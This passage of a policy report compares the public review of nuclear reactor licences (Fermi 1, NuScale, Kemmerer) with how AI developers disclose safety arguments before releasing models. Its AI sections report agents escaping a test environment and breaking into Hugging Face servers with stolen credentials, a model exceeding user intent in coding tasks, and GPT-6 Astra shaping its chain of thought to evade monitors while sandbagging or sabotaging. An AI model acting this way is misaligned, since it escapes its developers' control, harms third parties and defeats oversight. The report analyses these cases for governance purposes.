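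The letter became public because of an argument about money. On June 28, a House subcommittee accused the AEC of moving too slowly on nuclear power. The AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction, but its chairman, Lewis Strauss, replied that Cisler's group would break ground on August 8 and that he planned to attend.

The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the letter's conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee. He wanted more money for reactor research, and the safeguards committee's doubts were a good argument for it. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson about the letter. Anderson chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC and had long feuded with Strauss.

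Anderson asked for the whole letter. The AEC sent it with a request to keep it confidential, and he sent it back. Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, also asked for the letter but got only the public parts of the application. AEC officials argued that advisers would be less useful if outsiders could read their advice, and that a letter read on its own would mislead people about an unfinished review.

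But in June the head of the licensing division, Harold Price, had already given the company a copy of the letter. On July 11 the company amended its application and promised many of the experiments the committee wanted. The letter therefore improved the plan before the decision, though only the applicant had the chance to respond to it.

The commissioners voted 3–1 for a construction permit, with Murray against, and issued it on August 4. They left the split vote out of the press release. The partial leak's one visible effect on the decision was that Commissioner Harold Vance insisted on calling the permit "conditional" because people had publicly questioned the reactor's safety. The company would have to resolve the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. Rogers McCullough, the committee's chairman, didn't think the AEC had gone against the committee's advice, because the agency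 clearly intended to tie its own fast reactor research to the project.

### The unions' challenge

Anderson and his allies looked for someone to challenge the permit. Governor Williams declined after his own advisers found the permit's conditions adequate. On August 31, three labor unions with many members in the area petitioned for a hearing. Besides their safety concerns, the unions wanted the government rather than private utilities to develop nuclear power. The AEC released the full letter in October and admitted that asking Congress to keep it confidential had been a mistake.

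At a hearing that ran on and off from January to August 1957, the unions' lawyer questioned four members of the safeguards committee, who all stood by the letter. Price warned the AEC's consultants that testifying might break conflict-of-interest laws, and no nuclear expert testified voluntarily for the unions. The AEC refused to suspend the permit while the case was pending, so construction continued. It upheld the permit in December 1958, more than two years after the unions' petition.

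An appeals court ruled for the unions in 1960, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling, seven to two, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The Court held that the AEC could put off its definitive safety finding until the company asked to operate the plant. It didn't decide whether the plant was safe. Justice Douglas objected that by then, with millions of dollars spent, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant."

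The AEC had replied to this argument in advance, saying that the company was knowingly taking a financial risk and that any pressure to approve operation would be "quite absurd". That seems too confident, since a finished reactor is even harder to reject than a half-built one.

### The rule Congress wrote

Anderson's staff studied the AEC's licensing procedures, and in March 1957 he introduced a bill to open them up. The AEC opposed most of it. Price thought published reports would be less candid, and Commissioner Willard Libby feared that good people would refuse to serve. When the AEC polled the safeguards committee's members, even most of them didn't want their reports to be released routinely.

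In 1957, Congress put Anderson's changes into *Public Law 85-256*, which also provided government insurance for reactor accidents. The law made the committee's reports public and required the AEC to hold a hearing on every power reactor application, even if no one asked for one.

The fear about recruitment seems to have been exaggerated, since the committee has continued to find specialists to serve. The fear about candor is harder to check because nobody knows what the members would have written in private, but they were at least blunt about NuScale.

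### Whether the letter predicted the accident

The committee continued to review Fermi 1. ACRS's *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) dealt with the company's request to run the reactor at very low power. On October 5, 1966, part of the fuel melted while operators were raising the power. The accident does not necessarily prove that the committee had been right ten years earlier.

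According to Touran (2022), the accident happened because a strip of zirconium broke off below the core and blocked 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted. The 1956 letter had not mentioned such a blockage, and the instability that had worried the committee most did not cause the accident.

The strip was connected to another of the committee's worries, that melted fuel could collect and restart the chain reaction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* explains that designers had put cone-shaped metal guides under the core, partly to spread out melted fuel and make this less likely. The zirconium protected those guides from the heat. *Meltdown Proof*, also from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the zirconium as a safety upgrade that the builders added late in construction. So a part meant to limit the damage from a meltdown caused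 a smaller one. The committee had asked for proof that falling fuel couldn't collect in this way, but that doesn't establish that its letter led the builders to add the zirconium.

In a separate letter that summer, Brooks came closer than the committee had in its letter to anticipating what went wrong. He argued that new technologies always bring surprises, many of them from "matters of apparently trivial detail", and he wanted a prototype for that reason. A prototype might not have revealed this problem, because the builders added the zirconium late and the prototype might not have had it.

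Three years later, ACRS's *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) reviewed the company's preparations to restart the reactor. This time the law required the report to be made public, so nobody had to leak it.

### NuScale: a flaw the committee found in time

NuScale Power wanted the NRC to certify a small reactor that would cool itself in an emergency without pumps. As in many reactors, the cooling water contains dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons and so helps hold back the chain reaction.

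The committee chose a few subjects that cut across the whole design instead of working through the application chapter by chapter. ACRS slides on this plan list boron dilution as one of them. The problem could develop as follows:

1. In an accident, water in the reactor boils and the steam leaves most of its boron behind.
2. The steam condenses into water that contains very little boron.
3. This water runs back and collects in the downcomer, the space through which water flows down before it rises into the core.
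4. If something then pushes it into the core, the chain reaction could restart and the power could rise fast enough to damage the fuel.

NuScale's analysis indicated that the core would be covered with water and have enough boron right after the emergency system started, according to ACRS's *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*. The danger came later, including when operators tried to bring the reactor back to normal, so an analysis that ended once the core was covered would have missed it.

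Committee members raised the problem in meetings early in 2020. In an internal report written on February 27, NuScale blamed the problem partly on its failure to follow up on an earlier expert review of the physical effects it needed to analyze. The NRC official who described the report said it came after the committee's meetings, which is fairly good evidence that the meetings prompted it.

NuScale changed the design so that more boron would mix with the returning water. At a meeting in April, committee member José March-Leuba pointed out that the fix relied on ten valves all working, and called them "10 single failure points". In June the committee told the NRC it could not reach a final conclusion on the reactor's safety until someone resolved the issue, as Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project* reported. The NRC staff replied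 that they would check whether the changes affected their own conclusions about risk.

One of those staff members, Lu, wrote in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation* (2020) that the changes could reduce dilution before the emergency cooling system started, but that a problem remained afterwards. He marked the report as containing proprietary and export-controlled information, so an outside engineer with the same doubt presumably couldn't have used his analysis before the decision was made.

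NuScale amended its application again, and at the end of July ACRS supported approval. It said the amendment addressed the safety concerns from its boron review, but it also asked to see three unfinished pieces of work later: tests of the emergency valves, a safe way to recover from an accident that had diluted the boron, and an updated estimate of the plant's overall risk. In August the NRC staff agreed that the agency should certify the design, with some exclusions, and acknowledged the committee's request, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*.

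March-Leuba followed up in October with his own letter, which gave recommendations for studying accidents that start when the water is already short of boron. ACRS (2020), a November letter about the staff's answer, lists the whole exchange. The NRC certified the design in January 2023.

This is the clearest technical success among the reactor cases. The committee raised a serious problem before the decision, the company changed its design, and the staff had to answer in writing. The case also supports the members' claim that reviewing the whole plant adds something, because boron dilution depends on how several systems work together over time.

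The NuScale case is weaker evidence for publishing early. The committee members, NRC staff and company engineers who worked on the problem all had access to confidential material. Journalists and other outsiders could follow the argument, but they don't seem to have found the flaw or suggested the fix. If the committee had met in private, NuScale would probably have changed its design anyway.

Publicity may still have helped indirectly. Once the committee had said in a public letter that it couldn't vouch for the reactor, approving it without an answer would have been awkward for the NRC. In 1956 the AEC could avoid this problem by withholding the committee's letter on Fermi 1.

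### Kemmerer: a fast review of a familiar kind of reactor

In March 2024 TerraPower applied to build a reactor called Natrium at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Like Fermi 1, it is a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium, though it isn't designed as a breeder. It would normally supply 336 megawatts of electricity, and up to 500 for short periods by drawing on heat stored in molten salt.

The NRC sped up the review twice. In February 2025 it expected to finish the staff's safety evaluation in June 2026, according to Power Magazine's *Kemmerer 1—TerraPower’s Pioneering Fourth-Generation Nuclear Project—Hits Key NRC Milestone* (2025). In July the NRC (2025) moved the target up to the end of 2025. By then the executive order had also directed the committee to focus on new and unusual issues.

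| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 3, 2025 | TerraPower revises its application |
| October 7 | NRC releases the staff's slides for the first subcommittee meeting |
| October 8–9 | First subcommittee meeting |
| October 20 | NRC releases the slides for the second |
| October 21–23 | Second subcommittee meeting |
| November 5–6 | Full committee finishes its review |
| November 16 | Committee sends its letter |
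| December 1 | NRC announces that the staff's safety evaluation is complete |
| March 4, 2026 | NRC announces that the commissioners have authorized the permit |

Outsiders had been able to read the public part of the application for well over a year, but they got the staff's slides for each meeting only one day ahead. ACRS was short of time too, because the staff were still sending it draft chapters of their evaluation shortly before the November meeting. Three of the chapters weren't public, and the staff warned that any of them could change.

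The committee was already familiar with the design because it had been reviewing separate technical reports on it since 2024. ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025) supported the permit. The committee was impressed that the reactor could shut down safely without electricity or help from an operator. It also listed eight subjects that would need special attention when TerraPower applied to operate the plant, including sodium fires, earthquakes and how the reactor would respond to a sudden increase in power.

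Some of the gaps are large. TerraPower's application didn't discuss the uncertainties in several complex calculations, or how much margin remained before a safety limit. The cooling system relies on long air passages, and the company had not yet shown a reliable way to keep them open. The heat exchanger between the sodium and the molten salt was among the least mature parts of the plant.

The committee also considered what happens if fuel melts and collects in a more reactive shape. Designers of earlier sodium reactors assumed this could happen and checked whether the containment would survive. At the operating stage, TerraPower plans to show that such an accident is too unlikely to account for in the design.

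That plan matters for the reactor's containment. Natrium has a functional containment, a series of barriers that together hold in radioactive material. Some of these barriers can leak more than the containments of earlier sodium reactors, and some don't have to meet the strictest safety standards. The committee thought it reasonable to expect that TerraPower could justify this later. The sodium stays near normal air pressure, so little pressure would push radioactive material out, and the metal fuel is less likely than older oxide fuel to cause a violent surge if it melts. But if TerraPower can't rule out the severe accident, it may also need a stronger containment.

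Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, made much the same point in early December 2025, after the staff had finished. He accused the staff of meeting the deadline by putting off serious questions until the operating license, and said that adding a conventional containment would be impractical once construction was under way.

His first charge is less serious than it sounds. The committee's letter confirms that many questions were left open, but the two-stage system, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1961, allows this. The objection about containment is stronger. A company can redo a calculation or move a pump after it gets a construction permit, but it can't easily put a different building around a reactor. The NRC (2025) announced that the staff had found no safety reason to refuse the permit, but neither that conclusion nor the committee's letter removes this difficulty.

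The commissioners made their decision three months after that announcement, so they had enough time to consider Lyman's objection. The NRC (2026) described the permit as its first approval in ten years to build a commercial reactor and stressed that its decisions were timely and predictable.

In 1956 the committee said that it lacked the information to vouch for a sodium reactor, but in 2025 it recommended going ahead with one despite lacking some of the same kinds of information. Its standards haven't necessarily slipped. Engineers have learned a great deal about such reactors since 1956, Natrium has safety features that Fermi 1 lacked, and the members were answering a narrower question about permission to build. The faster schedule could also have made them more willing to postpone difficult questions, but one letter can't show whether it did.

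### How open to challenge each decision was

| Condition | Fermi 1 | NuScale | Kemmerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could see the argument | The application, plus the leaked conclusions of the committee's letter | Yes, except for confidential material | Yes, except for confidential material and some staff drafts |
| They had time and data to test it | Five weeks with the leaked conclusions | Months, without the most detailed analyses | Over a year with the application, one day with each set of staff slides |
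| They could reach the decider | No formal hearing until after the permit | Open meetings and public comments | Open meetings and letters to the NRC |
| The decider was undecided and expected to answer | Doubtful: the chairman had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking | Largely: the staff answered the committee in writing | Unclear: the committee asked for no formal reply |

The 1957 law made the biggest difference to the first condition. The public no longer has to rely on a commissioner's testimony to learn what the committee thinks. Outsiders can also listen to its meetings more easily than before. For Kemmerer, they could join online or by phone, according to PRIA's *ACRS Gears Up for Nuclear Plant Safety Review Sessions* (2025), a summary of the official notice.

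The law did less for people who wanted an answer. The committee ended its Kemmerer letter by saying that it wasn't requesting a formal response from the staff. That makes sense if the members were satisfied and planned to return to the subject. But an outsider who shared their concern about sodium fires lost a chance to read the staff's reply, and the letter mentions discussions only with the staff and TerraPower. (Letters of this kind usually mention only those two, so this doesn't prove that nobody else spoke.)

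In all three cases, the changes to the reactor came from people who had access to more than the public file. Cisler's company promised new experiments after Price privately gave it the committee's letter, and NuScale redesigned its cooling system after questions from committee members. Outsiders had more effect on the rules. The unions failed to stop Fermi 1, but because of the dispute over the committee's letter, every later critic had the right to read the committee's advice.

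TerraPower's critics can use that right again when the company applies to operate its reactor. They already know which eight subjects the committee wants to examine, and they have years to prepare while TerraPower builds the plant.

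## What AI developers publish, and when

TerraPower's critics could read most of its application for well over a year before the NRC decided on it. OpenAI published its full safety report on GPT-6 Astra, an AI model with unusual hacking ability, on the day it released the model in September 2026. By then, OpenAI had already tested the model, written the safety argument and judged it good enough.

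The timeline for drugs and reactors doesn't quite fit AI. AI developers file no public application, and what outsiders tell them before a release usually stays private until then. Developers also tend to release a model in steps, first to chosen partners and then to everyone else. A system card published at the first step comes after the decision to release to partners but before the decision to release to everyone, much as the reasons for a reactor's construction permit come before the decision on its operating license.

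### What the law requires on release day

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most powerful, or "frontier", AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains.

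New York's RAISE Act sets the same deadline. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it applies from January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI law by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter send a report on each of their riskiest models to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models.

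| Rule | When the report is due | Who gets it | Must the public see it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Before or at deployment | The public | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Before or at deployment | The public | No |
| EU code of practice | By the time the model goes on the market, with short extensions in some cases | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | No |

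A company can meet both states' deadlines by publishing its report at the same time as it releases the model. Under the EU code, a regulator gets the fuller document, but outsiders don't, so they can't challenge its argument.

The reports don't have to contain much argument. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists required contents that include the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer, most of which is product information. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though they may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

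The contact requirement gives outsiders a limited channel, but the developer, unlike the FDA with its docket, doesn't have to consider their submissions before acting.

Both states do require one earlier disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a general framework for managing severe risks. Outsiders can argue about a developer's rules before a particular model exists, much as they can argue about the NRC's safety standards. But they can't see how the developer has applied those rules to a new model until the model is released.

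Even so, these laws are stricter than earlier practice. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public, and it published the model card (its name for a system card) about three weeks later. SB 53 would now require a report by the first day of such a release. But the law exempts giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it, and a company could argue that an "experimental" version qualifies.

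### GPT-5.6: thirteen days between two cards

OpenAI came closest to the FDA's sequence with GPT-5.6, a family of three models. It published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on June 26, when only a small group of trusted partners could use the models. The US government had seen the models' capabilities in advance and asked OpenAI to limit access at first. OpenAI planned a general release "in the coming weeks" with an updated card, and published that card, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on July 9.

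Outsiders therefore had almost two weeks with a detailed safety document before most people could use the models. Critics usually get two business days with the documents for an FDA panel. The safety document also included a finding that OpenAI might have preferred to play down. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, although it rarely did so.

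At least one critic, Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-5.6*, reviewed the card while he waited for the general release. He complained that it lacked a lot of what Anthropic, a rival developer, puts in its cards. But he and other readers outside the preview couldn't check the results by testing the models.

OpenAI gave the models the same risk ratings in the July card as in June. The government had the most visible effect on the release of any outsider, and it had obtained the preview privately before the public saw anything. OpenAI kept testing during the preview and intended to fix any new ways around its safeguards, so the delay may have made the models safer even if no reader of the card contributed.

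### GPT-6 Astra: an early warning and a late argument

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was preparing to release it at the time, so whether the company could control its models was already a public question.

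| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI warns that Astra may have reached its highest level of cyber risk |
| Late August | METR, an independent evaluator, reports on the Hugging Face break-in |
| September 1 | OpenAI publishes a summary of its safety argument for Astra |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra to selected organizations and publishes the system card |
| September 4 | Critical press coverage of the card appears |
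| September 9 | A US senator asks why OpenAI deployed Astra; OpenAI revises the card |
| September 22 | OpenAI corrects some health results in the card |

In the first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had concluded only the night before that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" rating. Under its published framework, a model is Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

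OpenAI also slowed Astra's development, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

OpenAI disclosed the danger before making its decision, but it had not yet disclosed an argument that it could manage that danger. The case also shows that a developer can change course before a release. OpenAI's own tests prompted the change, not a critic. But because the company had published its framework three years earlier, ignoring a result rated Critical under its own rules would have been awkward.

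OpenAI then published its argument for release in *Path to Astra* (2026), two days before the launch. By then the company had confirmed the Critical rating and decided that its safeguards were sufficient. It left further details of its testing for the system card. It gave no release date, so critics didn't know they had two days to respond. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company declined to be more specific than "soon".

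The two days for Astra ended with its release. Moderna's critics also had two days, but they were preparing for a public meeting held weeks before the FDA's decision.

In its September 1 post, OpenAI described several layers of protection against hackers: the model refuses harmful requests, other software looks for dangerous exchanges, and the company investigates suspicious accounts. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, the main GPT-5.6 model. About one attempt in twelve therefore got past Astra's own refusals. A careful reader could have asked how many would get past all the layers combined, a figure that was not in the post.

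In another test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set very hard tasks and left decoy systems within reach to see whether the model would attack those instead. With OpenAI's usual safeguards off, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Two days later, the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gave Sol's rate as 48% in what seems to be the same test. The difference could have an innocent explanation, such as a different definition of an attempt. An NRC reviewer would have asked about the discrepancy before the decision.

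More seriously, the post left out a weakness in one of the protections it described. OpenAI said it used software that reads Astra's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, and stops the model if it appears to be doing something unauthorized. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that this reasoning had become a less reliable guide to the model's behavior. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught.

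OpenAI gave two reasons not to be too alarmed. It had found these weaknesses mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol did. That is a reasonable defense, and the company was candid in listing the problem among the most important facts about the launch. But the problem affected one of the protections OpenAI had cited two days earlier in concluding that Astra was safe to release, and people who read only the September 1 post could not have known to ask about it.

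Outsiders raised questions after the model's release. The next day, The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) mentioned in its headline the model's ability to hide. On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI, asking among other things why it had deployed a model it knew to be harder to monitor, only weeks after its agents had broken into another company (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). His question would have been more useful in August, before the release, because by September OpenAI could answer it only by defending a decision it had already carried out.

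On September 9, the day of the senator's letter, OpenAI revised the card's section on *alignment*, meaning how far a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. It explained which tests it had built after training and how the decoy test related to the model's training. It added that observing no failures doesn't prove a model reliable in other settings. In a section on whether Astra games its tests, it removed a chart to reduce confusion. The change log gives no cause for these revisions, so they may or may not have been a response to critics. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up incorrectly.

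Outsiders could therefore read a better card three weeks after release than on release day. None of the logged changes affected the model or its safeguards, although this kind of log might not record such an effect. If OpenAI had published the card as a draft in August, the same corrections could have come before the decision.

The staged release helped a little. Most paying customers got Astra over the following days, and OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. Someone who found a dangerous flaw on September 3 could in theory have stopped the wider release, but OpenAI had already announced that release.

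### Outsiders who test before the public reads

Some outsiders examine models before release. The Astra card includes evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. These evaluators could raise problems while OpenAI was still able to hold the model back. Everyone else read about their work on release day, when OpenAI published the full card.

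Apollo itself considers this kind of testing inadequate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in making this argument because it wants to do the embedded work, but the example supports the argument. The example also means that release is sometimes the wrong decision to focus on. If a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, outsiders would have to see the safety argument before the developer starts using the model internally.

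In 2025, OpenAI ran one of the more useful experiments in outside review before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download and modify such models, and the developer can't take them back, so early criticism should, in theory, matter most for them. OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss by retraining it, and asked outside experts, including METR, to criticize its method. OpenAI changed some of the testing on their advice, and the system card lists which recommendations it adopted and which it did not.

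OpenAI's exchange with the experts resembles the reactor committee's exchange of letters with the NRC staff, except that OpenAI chose the experts and published the exchange only when it released the models.

In October 2025, Anthropic tried publishing a longer argument after release. The partly redacted pilot report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4, released in May, might sabotage the company's work or safeguards. METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. The review came five months too late to affect the release, but it gave Anthropic criticisms to consider before making the same kind of argument for later models. Capricor's first rejection letter was similarly useful to outsiders.

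Members of Congress have obtained less data than invited evaluators. On August 10, 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs of the security incidents it had disclosed in July. The company replied on August 31, three days before it released Astra, and referred him to a technical talk, a blog post and the outside assessments. Casar called the reply "insufficient" because it did not include the logs (Office of Representative Casar). OpenAI may have had good security reasons to withhold them. The FDA also withholds patients' raw records, but its own statisticians can examine them.

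### The dismissed researchers

An outside evaluator depends on a developer's employees to explain what it is evaluating. Such contact is at the center of a dispute at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the fall of 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on October 2 and mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

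OpenAI gave its account a week later. It said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had shared.

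The researchers had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote separately that he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

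The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still pass on something he shouldn't, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell what happened without seeing the messages and the policy.

The researchers also wrote that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They are an interested party, but the effect is plausible whichever account is right. Employees now know that contact with an approved evaluator can contribute to a dismissal, and if Korbak's account is accurate, they don't know where the limit is. The AEC's warning to its consultants in the Fermi 1 case could have had a similar effect.

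The FDA published Tristan Massie's review of aducanumab, so he could tell the public that the evidence for the drug was too weak without contacting anyone privately. An AI researcher who disagrees with a release has no such routine outlet. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but its list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators.

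### Evaluators inside the company

In their letter, the three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on September 12 to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

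The first agreements came two months later. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, the company named four organizations:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run so far of one particular kind, in which the model learns by trial and error. It can set its own priorities within the agreed limits.
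- Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal alignment tests, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but also publish some findings.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agreed, although he thought highly of the four choices and welcomed the work, which OpenAI had allowed voluntarily.

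In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research plans two public reports on its work with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

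That right is valuable because it lets Apollo tell readers how much a deletion matters, which readers of an FDA briefing document often can't judge for themselves. The rule on conversations, however, gives the public less than the reactor committee's transcripts do. When an OpenAI engineer explains something important to Apollo, the public may learn only that Apollo asked the company to confirm something and the company declined.

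Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining control, that hard testing doesn't bring out such behavior, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Together these claims outline a safety case. Because the outline was published before anyone has finished testing it, critics can already see which claims to challenge. The Astra card gives them a reason to start with the claim about monitors.

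The pilot concerns training and internal use, so it reaches OpenAI's decisions earlier than a test of a finished model would. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, also argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing certain large training runs, and describes full safety cases as a goal. OpenAI's staff would then have to set out their reasoning before the decision. The documents would help outside critics only if the company also published them by then, or at least showed them to evaluators who were free to discuss them.

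### How open to challenge a release is

Outsiders can see much of a developer's argument on release day. The Astra card is too long for most people to read in full, but OpenAI put several unflattering findings on its first pages. Before release day, outsiders see much less, and what they see may omit the weakest part of the argument. The GPT-5.6 preview was an improvement, but it happened because the government asked for a limited start.

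Outsiders can try an AI model the day it is released, which critics of a drug or a reactor can't do. Thousands of people looking for flaws will find some that the developer missed. This is the best argument for publishing at release and not worrying too much about the weeks before. But these people can't run the model without its safeguards, read its training records or check how it behaved inside the company, and several of the most serious questions about Astra required that kind of access. Few evaluators get such access before release, and the developer picks them.

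Outside critics have mostly informal channels. They can write a blog post, use the contact address that the law requires, or persuade a senator to send a letter. Invited evaluators can speak to the people responsible, but only on terms the company sets. There is no public meeting before release where outsiders can question the company's engineers about the safety argument.

The last condition is the hardest to meet because the company that makes the argument also makes the decision and earns the revenue. OpenAI showed in August that it would delay a model because of its own evidence, and it answered the gpt-oss reviewers point by point. It did both voluntarily. It published its argument for Astra only after it had accepted that argument. However, a developer can restrict a model that runs on its own computers much faster than a regulator can withdraw a drug, so a late objection has a better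 chance of making a difference than it would at the FDA, if the company is willing to listen. A developer can't restrict an open-weight model this way after releasing it.

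## Whether an advisory committee would work for AI deployment

People who call for an "FDA for AI" are usually thinking of the agency's power to refuse a product. They pay less attention to its practice of publishing the evidence and letting outsiders question it before the agency decides. In 2026 the US government drew up a framework for reviewing some AI models before release, but it has not published it.

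### The early proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, considered in *Safe before sale* (2023) how to apply the FDA's methods to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. According to *Safe before sale*, the FDA approves a company's test protocols as well as judging the results. Under such a rule, an AI developer would have to say which tests it planned to run, and what would count as failing, before it saw any results. Capricor's changing statistical plans show why that could be useful.

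The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, argued in a memo that the FDA's approach fits finished applications better than the general models they are built on. A regulator can check whether a program that suggests insulin doses is safe and effective for that purpose, but a general model has no single purpose to check, and the institute thought the difficulties at that level might be impossible to solve. It still saw a lot to copy in the FDA's approach, and pointed out that review before sale makes the manufacturer prove that a product is safe, so that the public doesn't have to prove harm afterwards.

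*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) makes the most careful comparison between drug and AI regulation. It defines *approval regulation* as mandatory testing plus a government veto that depends on the results. Approval regulation works for drugs because the product is a specific molecule, companies find it hard to hide their trials, and doctors already know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage.

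AI models fit this pattern badly. A developer or a customer can change a model's behavior after the tests. Testers mostly look for dangers that somebody has already imagined, and a model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Carpenter and Ezell thought the greatest obstacles were enforcement and the lack of an established measure of catastrophic risk.

Carpenter and Ezell didn't conclude that approval regulation was impossible for AI. In 1906 Congress gave the federal government power only to inspect most drugs and remove them after they went on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that drugs work until 1962. Given that history, a panel with no veto would be a plausible early step. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that learning by experience is dangerous if people can't recover from the first serious failure.

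*Certified Safe* (2024), a longer study, urged governments to seriously consider approval regulation and listed what they should put in place first. Carpenter and Ezell mention safety cases only briefly, citing a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues as an example of new ways to document test results.

An official needs a defensible estimate of the risk to refuse an AI model, but a member of an advisory panel can raise a concern without one. For example, the member can ask what would happen if a particular test were misleading, much as Petti asked how far a reactor's safety depended on a computer model that might be wrong.

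### Washington's private review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order requiring developers to prove such models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Enterprise DNA, citing Bloomberg. The White House soon retreated. Tech Policy Press reports that the chief of staff played down Hassett's remarks inside the administration, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser, worried that even voluntary reviews might become compulsory.

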